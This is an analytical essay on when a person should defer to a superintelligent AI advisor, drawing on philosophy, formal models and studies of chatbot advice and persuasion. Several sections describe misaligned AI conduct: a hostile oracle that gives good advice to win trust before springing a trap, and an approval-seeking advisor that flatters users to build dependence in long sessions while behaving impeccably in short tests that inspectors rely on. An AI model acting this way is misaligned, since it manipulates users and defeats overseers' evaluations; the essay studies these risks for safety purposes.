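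The last of these situations would arise easily but might be brief. Perhaps Ana's father has told her privately that he would be relieved if she left. The advisor may not know this, so she has a reason it hasn't considered. But she can tell it, and Lange himself suggests asking the system for an updated assessment. Once it has taken the new fact into account, she has no more reason to overrule it than before. She would have a lasting reason only if she knew something she couldn't put into words or didn't want to share.

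Ana would have trouble gathering evidence of the advisor's errors because she would need many right answers from some other source. An advisor that was wrong three times in a hundred would still have about a one in five chance of getting at least 99 out of 100 checked answers right. Even if she discovered its true error rate, it would still be right in about 93% of its disagreements with her. To justify overruling it, she would need to find a kind of question on which it did worse than she did.

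No human could be as reliable as a superintelligent advisor, but a second such advisor could. Suppose Ana has two advisors that are each right 99% of the time and make independent mistakes. They will disagree on about 20 questions in 1,000. On those, their verdicts cancel out, so her own judgment, which is right 70% of the time, decides the matter. If the advisors shared training and blind spots, they would disagree less often, and she would have fewer chances to decide.

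An advisor working alone would have nobody better to defer to, but present AI systems often defer to others. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) simulated users who rejected answers from 14 language models. In 57% of the replies about health advice, the models deferred to an outside expert or source, often by recommending a doctor.

That leaves questions outside the advisor's validated domain, which seem to me the most promising ground for withholding deference.

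People can check a forecast of crop prices by waiting, but they cannot check advice about which life to choose this way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that trust earned on verifiable questions might generalise to less verifiable ones. But this is a hope about how people will extend their trust, and a good record on prices is weak evidence of good advice about lives. Ana could therefore decline to defer on the largest questions. Nobody has validated her own judgment about them either, so although Lange's condition allows her to decide for herself, it does not show that she would decide better.

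### Deferring about values

The calculation assumes that a question has a right answer and that the advisor is better at finding it. Whether Ana owes it to her parents to keep the farm may not be that kind of question. Even if it is, the advisor's success rate would be hard to measure, because people would already need to know the correct answers to score the advisor's. Lackey quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who observes that experts are easiest to identify when there is an independent check on who gets things right, and that moral expertise has no such check.

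Zagzebski's second test for authority might avoid this problem. I may treat someone as an authority if I conscientiously judge that beliefs I take from them are more likely to survive my later reflection than beliefs I work out alone. An advisor that could foresee which choice Ana would still endorse in ten years could pass this test without settling any dispute in moral philosophy.

But Ana might come to endorse either choice after living with it, in which case the test would not favour either. Lackey also objects that closed communities, including cults, pass the test easily because they have shaped the outlook with which their members reflect. An advisor that Ana had consulted since childhood could pass for the same reason, however good its intentions.

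Even if the advisor knows the moral answer and Ana knows that it does, Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that Ana would still have reason not to simply take its word. On Hills's view, morality asks people to understand why an act is right and to act for the reasons that make it right. If Ana stays only because the advisor says she ought to, she may do the right thing without being able to explain why it is right.

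David Enoch argues in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that if deferring would lower the risk of wronging other people, someone who insists on her own judgment exposes them to extra risk for the sake of her own moral achievement. Paulina Sliwa adds that a person who suspects herself of bias cannot rely on further reflection to remove it, since the reflection may be biased too. Ana has wanted the job for years and might well suspect herself of bias.

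Hills's argument is more persuasive when a mistake would harm Ana, and Enoch's is more persuasive when it would harm her parents. Her actual decision affects all of them, so neither argument settles whether she should defer.

### The worth of judging for oneself

Immanuel Kant and John Stuart Mill both thought that using one's own judgment has a value that doesn't depend on getting the answer right. In *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Kant criticises people who remain immature because it is comfortable to rely on a book for their understanding, a pastor for their conscience and a doctor for their diet. He expects people who start thinking for themselves to make a few mistakes and then learn. Ana could learn a great deal this way, but she would never catch up with a superintelligence. If she should still rely on her own judgment, it must be because using it is worthwhile in itself.

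Mill argues in *On Liberty* (1859) that people usually know their own circumstances and feelings far better than anyone else does. This is not true of Ana if her advisor can predict her reactions better than she can. Mill also argues that people develop their powers of perception, judgment and moral feeling only by making choices. Someone whom others guided safely along a good path would not develop these powers, however accurate the guidance was.

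Neither philosopher gives Ana much reason to reject an answer once she has heard it. If she rejects it to exercise her own judgment, she will be acting on a view she has reason to think is about 98% likely to be wrong. Their arguments give her better reason to make up her mind before she asks, or not to ask some questions at all.

### Good will that the listener cannot verify

Ana's advisor is benevolent, but she may have no way to confirm this. The chess-oracle proposal shows why by dropping the assumption of benevolence. The player knows how likely the oracle is to be friendly or hostile, but not which it is. The paper describes how to train such oracles but reports no games.

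Suppose a hostile advisor would give Ana the wrong answer 99% of the time. If she had to follow all of her advisor's advice or none of it, she should follow it only if she were more than about 70% sure the advisor was friendly. A clever saboteur would be more selective about when to mislead her, and the paper uses two simple games to show when a player could detect one.

In the first game, the player opens two doors in turn, and the oracle recommends a door each time. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A friendly oracle starts by recommending the great prize. A hostile one would never do this, because no later harm could make up for giving the prize away. A player who finds the great prize behind the first door can therefore safely trust the second recommendation.

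The second game adds a trap that goes off only if the player opens its door second. The trap does much more harm than the great prize does good, so a hostile oracle will now let the player win the great prize to earn their trust. A friendly oracle can't set itself apart, because a hostile one would copy whatever it did. If Ana has had years of excellent advice about seed and machinery, and now asks about the farm itself, her situation may be like the second game.

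Human experts can also be competent without having good will. *False Authorities* (Jäger 2024) discusses "predatory experts", who are competent but use their status as a cover for preying on others. Doubts about an advisor's good will give Ana a reason to keep her veto, but she still has to work out when to use it. They can also deprive her of good advice. The chess paper notes that a friendly oracle may need to suggest moves that both are strong and look strong to the player, so a benevolent advisor might hold back its best suggestions if they seem too strange.

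### What refusing good advice costs

Deference can also bring benefits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that well-curated AI advice could radically improve on unaided human judgment, even about politics and ethics. Advisors could predict the effects of policies, help design more humane regulations and identify policies that governments should abandon. If a health minister were asking the 1,000 questions instead of Ana, some of the 290 avoidable mistakes might lead to deaths.

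One concern in the paper is that leaders will use their veto too often. They may follow only the advice they already find appealing, much as officials today often choose advisers for loyalty or ideology instead of listening to impartial experts. The paper does not recommend leaving everything to superintelligence, partly because some important decisions will arise before superintelligent advisers exist.

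Refusing advice also becomes a greater disadvantage when other people follow it. Suppose that Ana keeps the farm and competes with a neighbour to rent a field. Each of them makes 100 yes-or-no decisions a year about sowing, repairs and sales, and each gets 70 right. If the neighbour starts following an advisor, he will get 99 right and can probably afford to pay more for the field. Ana's judgment is no worse than before, but she may now lose the field if she relies on it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the same pressure on a larger scale, where people voluntarily hand over more and more influence to systems more competent than they are. Competition could make this happen whether or not it leaves them better off.

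The speed of events adds to the pressure to defer. The paper describes a scenario in which the technological and political changes of the last century happen ten times faster, so that President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum in the Cuban Missile Crisis. He would have time to accept or reject an advisor's recommendation, but hardly any time to check it.

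## How reliance on an advisor grows with use

A leader with 20 minutes to decide may defer to an advisor all at once, but reliance can also build up slowly, without any pressure. Oberman gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them. A year later, the driver follows every turn and could not work out the route alone. The driver still wants to reach the same places but now rarely overrules the assistant.

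Oberman models how this reliance grows and examines which safeguards would limit the damage. Unlike Ana's well-meaning advisor, the advisor in this model is not assumed to be benevolent and seeks approval.

### The share of behaviour that follows the advice

Suppose that Ana keeps the farm and consults an advisor every week. The influence coefficient, ε, is the share of her behaviour that currently follows the advice. If ε is 0.2, she does what the advisor recommends in one week out of five, and in the other four she does what she would have done anyway. Oberman writes this as a mixture:

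xₜ₊₁ ∼ (1 − εₜ) T₀(xₜ) + εₜ D(xₜ, mₜ)

Here x is the state of the farm, t is the week and m is the advisor's message. T₀ gives the probabilities of next week's state if Ana acts on her own, and D gives them if she does what the message directs. The advisor has no effect when ε is 0 and runs the farm through her when ε is 1.

The second equation makes ε itself change from week to week:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) εₜ + η(mₜ) (1 − εₜ)

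The number η measures how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ measures how quickly reliance fades. A message can only change behaviour that does not yet follow the advice, so η is multiplied by 1 − ε. If every message has an η of 0.1 and δ is 0.05, ε rises from 0 to 0.1 in the first week and to 0.185 in the second, and eventually levels off at η/(η + δ), or two-thirds. If reliance never fades, ε approaches 1.

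### Why the guarantee shrinks

Ana's power, in Oberman's sense, is what she can guarantee whatever the advisor says. In his simplest example, a person chooses each round between a hard task they value, worth 1, and an easy alternative, worth 0. For Ana, the hard task is mending fences, which she would do every week if left alone. The worst advisor would always tell her to put it off, and she would comply in a share ε of the weeks, so she can guarantee only an average of 1 − ε per week.

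In the general proof, an advisor with a higher ε imitates one with a lower ε. For example, an advisor with an ε of 0.5 can reproduce anything an advisor with an ε of 0.2 could do by sending the weaker advisor's messages two-fifths of the time and otherwise recommending whatever Ana was about to do. The stronger advisor can therefore do at least as much harm as the weaker one, so Ana's guarantee can only fall or stay the same as ε rises.

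This argument works only if the advisor can recommend anything Ana might do without advice, a condition Oberman calls Echo. Without Echo, having influence can leave the advisor worse off. For example, an advisor that wanted the fences mended but could only say "put it off" would do better if Ana ignored it. Echo is a reasonable assumption for an advisor that can write any text.

Even a small ε can lead to a large loss. Oberman shows that the guarantee falls by at most ε/(1 − γ)², where the discount factor γ is how much a result next week counts compared with the same result this week. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.05, the bound allows a loss of 5 out of a possible 10. She might lose half of what she could have had by following one piece of advice in twenty, because one bad week can spoil all the weeks after it.

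### When cultivating dependence pays

Suppose the advisor's only reward is Ana's approval. Each round, it can either give its most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or cultivate reliance by sending a slightly less useful but more engaging or flattering message. Cultivating reduces Ana's approval that round by *c* but raises her reliance, ε, by η(1 − ε). Every later round then brings more approval, because someone who already defers to the advisor second-guesses it less. Oberman writes α for the extra approval per unit of ε.

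The gain in the next round is αη(1 − ε). It shrinks by a factor of 1 − δ each round as reliance fades, and the advisor also discounts each round by γ. Adding up all the later rounds, cultivating once is worthwhile if

γαη(1 − ε) / (1 − γ(1 − δ)) > *c*

For an advisor that starts with no influence, this rearranges to γ > *c*/(αη + *c*(1 − δ)). An advisor less patient than this threshold never cultivates. A more patient advisor cultivates at first, but the gain falls as ε rises, so the advisor eventually stops cultivating.

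In Oberman's numerical example, α is 1, *c* is 0.1, η is 0.01 and reliance does not fade, which puts the threshold at about 0.909. The advisor's γ is 0.95. Now suppose the conversation ends after a fixed number of rounds and ε then goes back to 0. In a 15-round session, cultivating in the first round pays off in 14 later rounds, and the discounted gains come to 0.097, just less than the cost of 0.1. With one more round they come to 0.102. Oberman's optimal advisor therefore never cultivates in 15-round sessions, and does in 16-round ones. His formulas also give the results for longer sessions:

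| Length of session | Gain from cultivating in the first round | Rounds spent cultivating | Final ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 rounds | 0.097 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 rounds | 0.102 | 1 | 1% |
| 50 rounds | 0.175 | 27 | 24% |
| No end | 0.190 | 64 | 47% |

Little changes for Ana between the first two rows, since an ε of 1% is hardly noticeable. The damage grows when the relationship is longer and the advisor more patient. If γ were 0.99 and the relationship had no end, the advisor would stop only when ε reached about 90%. Nobody has measured α, *c* or η for a real system, so the figure of 15 rounds has no special significance. But the example does show that the same advisor, with the same reward, can behave impeccably in short sessions and cultivate dependence in long ones, so a laboratory that tested it only in short conversations would find nothing wrong.

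### Checks, caps and resets

Suppose an inspector examines the advisor on the day Ana starts using it. She ignores everything it says, so ε, the most that any message can shift her behaviour, is 0. The inspector rules that no message may shift her behaviour by more than the current value of ε. Every message passes this test by definition, even as ε rises to 47%.

Setting a stricter limit on each message would not help, because a message can build Ana's reliance while recommending exactly what she would have done anyway, so that it doesn't change her choice that week. Oberman proves that for any loss short of the maximum, a patient enough advisor can exceed it while passing every inspection. The loss need not be large in every case, but the inspector can't infer anything about the eventual loss from the initial value of ε without also knowing how long the relationship will last.

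A cap keeps ε below some level whatever happens in the conversation. Ana could set one herself by consulting the advisor in only one week out of twenty, if it could not talk her out of the rule. She could then guarantee at least 95% of her fence-mending. The advisor would still have a reason to raise ε to the cap, and the cap would limit good influence along with bad. Oberman also doubts that caps would hold across a whole society, because the people enforcing them would be using advisors too.

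A reset returns ε to a fixed level after a set number of rounds, for example by wiping the advisor's memory. If sessions are short enough, cultivation has no time to produce a net gain, so the incentive for it disappears. But the reset doesn't limit the advisor's influence within a session. The main difficulty, it seems to me, is that a trusting person might begin each session with a high ε. Deleting the advisor's record of Ana would not make her forget that its last forty answers were right, and if her trust carries over, cultivation can produce a net gain in later sessions.

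Neither safeguard reverses what has already happened. Suppose again that the advisor is hostile, and that every week it recommends that Ana sell the farm, a mistake she could never undo. With a cap of 5%, the chance that she still owns the farm after 50 weeks is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Once she sells, the cap protects only what she can do without the farm, even though it has worked as intended throughout. Wiping the advisor's memory wouldn't bring the farm back either. Oberman therefore wants such safeguards in place from the start.

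### What survives if the advisor is benevolent

A benevolent advisor doesn't want approval for its own sake, so it has no reason to flatter Ana, but her reliance could still grow. In the model, ε depends on how strongly messages cultivate reliance and not on how good the advice is. Oberman chose this simplification so that the guarantees would hold for any advice. But Ana has good reason to defer to an advisor that is nearly always right, so accurate answers would build reliance by themselves. The most helpful message would then also be the one that cultivates the most reliance, and even a very impatient advisor would send it because it would lose nothing by doing so.

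A benevolent advisor might want its user to rely on it. If she does better whenever she follows its advice, it has a reason to encourage her to follow it more often. It would hold back only if it counted her independence as part of her good.

Oberman's index of a person's total loss is the harm from past steering plus the fall in the guarantee, minus a "benevolence credit" for how much better the advisor's actual messages are than the worst it could send. If an advisor always tells Ana to do what she was already going to do, and ε is 0.47, she can guarantee only 0.53 per week, but she mends the fences every week and actually gets 1. The credit is 0.47, and her total loss is zero. A more useful advisor, whose suggestions improved on her own plans, could make the index negative, which would mean she had gained overall.

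The guarantee is still 0.53 in either case. In Oberman's words, "Kindness does not restore the guarantee". If the advisor's kindness were certain to last, the missing 0.47 would make no practical difference, although someone who understands freedom as non-domination would still count it as a loss. The loss matters to everyone if the advisor's owner could sell or retrain it, because Ana could not then resist the new messages in the share of her life that follows the advisor's messages.

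### Following advice and thinking about it

The person in Oberman's model either does what the message directs or behaves as if it had never arrived. Oberman acknowledges that people also do something in between. A driver told to turn left may infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Someone who also uses the messages to form their own plans can guarantee at least as much as the person in the model, so the model may overstate their loss. When ε is 0 or 1, both can guarantee the same amount. It is an open question whether the guarantee for someone who forms their own plans falls steadily between those values.

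A related problem is how to measure ε. Suppose Ana follows the advisor 90% of the time but would refuse anything that looked ruinous. Her guarantee depends only on the share of advice she would follow whatever it said, which may be far less than 90%. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes a similar objection to statistics on AI use. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they have not necessarily lost any power that matters, and the post suggests interviewing users to find out. However, by refusing advice that looks ruinous, Ana may reject good advice, as already seen in chess, where some of the best moves look absurd.

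A single ε also applies to advice on every subject. Oberman calls this a caricature because people trust the same source to different degrees on different subjects. Ana might accept everything the advisor says about seed but ignore its opinion on whether to sell.

### When advice changes what people want

Oberman assumes that Ana always wants the same things and leaves changes in her desires for later work. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) start from such changes in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. They argue that an intent-aligned system, whose recommendations fit what people intend, is not safe on that basis alone, because it can also change what people intend.

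People probably wouldn't notice if an advisor changed what they wanted. According to one theory in neuroscience, the brain predicts what an action will do and compares the prediction with what happens, and a match produces the feeling of being in control. This comparison helps people tell whether they moved their own arm or somebody else moved it, but it doesn't help them work out where they got their goals. They could therefore feel in control while the advisor was changing those goals.

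In one set of simulations, a person repeatedly chooses among four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run. The value they place on each action drifts at random, and at first they usually keep choosing all four over 10,000 choices. Then a truthful AI that knows exactly what the person values recommends whichever action they value most. Each recommendation raises that value by only 1/200 the size of the random drift, but the person ends up choosing a single action.

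These small nudges add up because they always push the same way. Ten thousand nudges towards one action move its value by about 50 times the size of one random shock. Ten thousand random shocks mostly cancel out, typically leaving a value about 100 times the size of one shock from where it began. The two forces are therefore comparable, and the nudge reinforces itself because the AI next recommends the action whose value has risen. The narrowing was smaller, but still occurred, when the AI knew only the person's original values.

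Mitelut and colleagues built the effect of recommendations on values into the simulation, so it cannot show how strong that effect is in real people. It also does not test their claim that such systems would learn to make people's goals simpler and more predictable because simple goals are easier to satisfy. It does show that people's options can narrow without deceit, hidden aims or any reward for cultivating dependence. The simulated person even collects more reward than before, measured by the altered values. An advisor that judged its success by Ana's satisfaction would see nothing to correct.

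They propose making the system value people's future agency separately from everything else. It would add up the worthwhile goals a person could still achieve and penalise any recommendation that made one of them harder to reach, so that a gain in one goal could not simply offset a loss in another. They concede that this would be very hard to compute. The proposal also suits Ana's original decision poorly, because each choice rules out the other. An advisor that avoided closing off options could recommend only delay, and she would lose the post if she delayed past the end of the month.

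The simulations also include a simpler remedy, a hard limit on how far the AI can shift the value of any option. This necessarily preserved more of the person's choices. It resembles Oberman's cap, but limits influence over what people want rather than what they do.

### Skills lost through disuse

Oberman also leaves out that Ana may get worse at running the farm alone. He always compares her with herself before she had an advisor. If her skills fade, she can achieve less by herself even if ε stays the same, and neither a cap nor a reset restores what she has lost. This can happen without any incentive on the advisor's part, so benevolence alone does not prevent it.

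Some evidence suggests that skills fade in this way. *Competitive and Complementary Tools (2026)* reports that how well airline pilots fly manually depends far more on how recently they have practised than on their total experience. *The enrichment paradox (2026)* cites a finding that endoscopists who had worked with AI assistance for 12 weeks detected 21% fewer adenomas (precancerous growths) when they no longer had it. These are practised professional skills, and the ability to decide how to live may not fade in the same way.

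Ana's loss of skill would reinforce itself. At first, she got 70% of her yes-or-no questions right, while the advisor got 99% right. If disuse lowered her accuracy to 60%, the advisor would be right in 98.5% of their disagreements instead of 97.7%, so she would have more reason to defer and would practise even less. As long as she followed the advisor, she would still get 99% of the questions right and might never notice her decline. If the advisor became unavailable, she would get 60% right instead of her original 70%.

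*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation (2026)* models this loop, with reliance responding to performance and skill responding to practice. AI assistance can improve performance at first but leave it lower in the long run than if people had never used it, and small differences in initial skill can lead to very different outcomes. Ana's results need not decline if her superintelligent advisor never fails, but reliance could still do damage. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems (2026)* hypothesizes that people who rely on AI continue to do well in routine conditions but become less able to cope with disruption.

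In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) assumes, as this discussion does, that the AI acts in people's best interests, but he still expects them to lose their autonomy. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a court hands control of someone's affairs to a guardian. The singer Britney Spears lived under one for 13 years. The comparison is imperfect because Spears could not leave her conservatorship, whereas Ana can stop asking for advice whenever she likes. But after following advice for 13 years, Ana might no longer be able to run the farm without it.

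Regular practice is the obvious way to stay able to manage without the advisor. In the model in *The enrichment paradox*, people who do 20% of their tasks without AI keep most of their ability, though the figure depends on the model's assumptions. Practicing would also lead to more mistakes. If Ana answered 200 of her 1,000 questions alone, at her original accuracy of 70%, she would get 140 of them right instead of 198, so she would make 58 more mistakes.

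## What experiments with present AI advisors show

The chance that a message would send Ana abroad and the rate at which messages build her reliance were both invented figures. Experiments with existing chatbots have measured how often people act on a chatbot's advice, how having an answer available affects their own judgment, and how far a conversation can shift their opinions. None of these chatbots had anything like epistemic dominance over its users, so any conclusion about a superintelligent advisor is an extrapolation.

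### How often people act on a chatbot's advice

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a trial that resembles Ana's consultation. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,302 UK residents each talked to the language model GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most of them discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. The model also gave advice about hobbies, and 59.5% of the control group said they had followed it.

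People were not much more cautious when more was at stake. The researchers had GPT-4o rate how consequential, time-consuming and hard to reverse the main piece of advice in each conversation was. Even when these ratings were high, more than 60% of people followed the advice.

These figures don't measure ε, the share of behaviour that follows the advice. Someone who already meant to see a doctor, for example, counts as having followed the model's advice to see one. The trial also relied on people's own reports, and its software replaced any reply that looked harmful, so it did not test whether people would follow bad advice.

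*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether advice changes what people do. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and, for comparison, some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But those who had talked to it chose to give £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, and these differences could easily be due to chance. A modest effect is still possible, because the margin of error on the gap between the chatbot and no advice is about £6 either way.

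The chatbot did not push people very hard. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested £36.70 on average, close to the human advisers' average of £35.90. Maier and colleagues think it had adapted to the views of the people it advised. They had told it to give advice but not to raise or lower donations, so we can learn little from the experiment about a system that pursues a particular result. The experiment does suggest that people can find advice very convincing because it fits what they already intended to do.

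It is also unclear whether following a chatbot's personal advice helps people much. People who discussed a problem with GPT-4o felt slightly worse right after the conversation than those who discussed hobbies, but by the follow-up there was no difference. Those who followed the advice reported feeling better than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Longer use may not change this. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people who discussed emotional issues with an AI for a month had marginally worse emotional health afterward than people who discussed politics with it.

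Ana had good reason to defer to her advisor because of its track record. Most people in the Institute's trial followed the advice even though they had no such record to judge by. This suggests that people may come to rely on an advisor well before they have good reason to trust it. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a bad justification.

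### Saying "I don't know"

An advisor could affect people's judgment even when they don't intend to hand over a decision. One sign of independent judgment is knowing when you don't know enough to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. Some participants could consult a language model. The researchers chose questions the model nearly always got wrong, so that following it would not be a sensible way to answer correctly.

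In the first experiment, people without access to the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with access declined 6%. In a later experiment, the model's answer appeared on the screen automatically, and the rate fell from 35% to 1%. With no money at stake, people who had the model got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it, so some of them must have given up correct answers for the model's wrong ones. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the model and 75.9 with it.

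When people gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, they consulted the model less and overrode it more often. In the fourth experiment, these payments raised the rate at which people with the model declined to answer from 2% to 8%, compared with 41% among people who had the same payments but no model. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that the model changed people's willingness to withhold an answer, not their ability to do so.

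They did not test whether the same thing happens when the model is usually right. With an advisor that is right 99% of the time, people would have good reason to stop saying "I don't know", and their accuracy would go up. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because people became surer while relying on answers that were almost all wrong. If reading an answer makes Ana feel that she knows it, her sense of doubt will be a poor guide to the few answers she should check.

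### Handing over decisions, and approving of it

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use instead of running an experiment, analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. On their definition, an interaction disempowers someone to the extent that it gives them false beliefs about reality, leads them to value judgments that are not authentically their own, or leads them to act against their values. Disempowerment in this sense is close to the opposite of the second meaning of a free choice, acting on one's own reasons. Even a well-meaning AI risks disempowering people if it replaces their value judgments with its own. Deferring to an AI or losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if it has one of those three results.

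A transcript rarely shows someone's values, so the researchers rated the *potential* for disempowerment. They rated each kind as none, mild, moderate or severe. For actions, "none" means the user keeps control and gets help only with technical or minor tasks. Asking "should I send this now?" is mild, a pattern of asking what to do is moderate, and handing over many decisions in different areas of life is severe. For beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild and confirming a delusion is severe.

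Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe forms for value judgments and actions were rarer still, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for false beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Ana's question about her parents and her career is much more like the first group.

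Users usually asked Claude who was right in a quarrel or what to write to a partner, and they often accepted the reply as it stood. Some later regretted messages that Claude had drafted and felt that the words had not been their own.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when there were signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs. It was below average when users had acted against their own values, probably because the researchers often identified these cases by the regret users expressed.

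This matters because developers partly train chatbots on what people approve of. In Oberman's model, cultivating reliance loses the advisor some approval now but gains it more later, so short sessions can remove the incentive. If users approve of disempowering replies immediately, the advisor may have no early loss to make up, and short sessions would not help. The evidence that users do this is still indirect, because the ratings covered whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program developers use in training to predict which replies people will prefer. Choosing replies by its scores did not much change how common disempowering ones were.

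People may also be poor judges of whether they are being manipulated. In the donation experiment, participants who thought their advisor agreed with them tended to see it as less manipulative, whether it was a person or a chatbot. A benevolent advisor would not flatter Ana to win her approval. But a developer who judged benevolence by user satisfaction might not notice that the advisor it had built wasn't benevolent.

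The Claude study has four authors, two of whom list Anthropic as their affiliation, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. The ratings were within one level of a human rater's over 95% of the time, which is good enough for a general picture but leaves the exact rates uncertain. The study examined each conversation separately, so it could not show whether a person's reliance grew from one month to the next, which is the subject of Oberman's model.

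### How far a conversation can move an opinion

The studies so far mostly involve chatbots that were trying to help. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) instead told language models to argue for a position, so their results are about deliberate steering by an AI that may not be benevolent. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations in total. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plans before collecting the data.

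In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. They weren't told which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Compared with the control group, opinions moved towards the persuader's side by the following amounts:

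| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI led the elite debaters by 4.6 points. The researchers then invited the debaters back and let them practise against the AI, study their old transcripts, and see what the AI would have written in their place. This did not clearly improve their results, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

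But the AI lost its whole lead when the researchers made it write about as much as a debater and take about as long. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the restriction, the difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of under two points either way. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

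Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so a truthful advisor might be nearly as persuasive as a dishonest one. How strongly people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much it had actually made up.

The fourth experiment tested whether the AI could also change what people did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a fundraiser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group, and the fundraisers increased it by 6.6 pence.

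These results show that AI is more persuasive than skilled people, at least in text, but far from able to control what people think. A shift of 13 points would move someone from 40 to 53, enough to change sides, but someone who began at 20 would still be opposed. Among people who at first disagreed with the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of people. About half of those who talked to the AI therefore still didn't support the position, even though the AI was trying its best to persuade them.

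Most of the effect also wore off. When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Is there a ceiling on persuasion?

A sceptic could argue that these limits come from the listener, so a more intelligent persuader would face them too. People have settled attitudes and limited attention, they forget, and they may never have the conversation at all. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it is hard to keep people in a discussion for 14 minutes when they are not paid to take part, and that how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

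The slowed-down AI is the best evidence for a ceiling. If its advantage had come from understanding people better or choosing better arguments, some of it should have survived at 55 words per reply. The advantage seems to have come mainly from speed, which has diminishing returns. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points. The study's fitted curve is logarithmic, so another tripling, to about 110 claims, would add roughly another 4. At the AI's usual density, that is over 5,000 words in 14 minutes, faster than most people can read. If this pattern holds, even an AI with unlimited writing speed would soon be limited by how much a person can take in.

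Nobody knows why more claims persuade more people. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations that their data cannot distinguish. Each claim may add a little weight, a long list may look like a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. The first two explanations support a ceiling on persuasion. If the third is right, the AI needed many claims because it didn't know which one would convince its listener. An advisor that did know would need only that one, so it could write as briefly as a debater without being less persuasive.

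The experiments in which the AI argued about policy also fixed its general strategy, which was to provide information, and paired it with strangers. They measured how well a typical conversation works, averaged over many people. Ana's advisor would instead search for the message that works best on her. In the earlier example with independent messages, that search raised its chance of success from 10% to 88%. We can't tell from an average whether many of the half of opponents who held out against the AI would have given way to a different argument, or whether they are like the version of Ana who is set on the farm, whom no message will move.

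There is a little evidence on how much knowing the listener adds to an advisor's influence. In the Institute's trial, giving GPT-4o people's questionnaire answers and background details raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. A sceptic could reasonably cite this small gain as evidence that such knowledge matters little. Luettgau and colleagues think the gain may be a lower bound, since chatbots in daily use can draw on hundreds of conversations with the same person. Neither the questionnaire nor a long chat history would let an advisor come close to foreseeing how someone will respond to each possible sentence.

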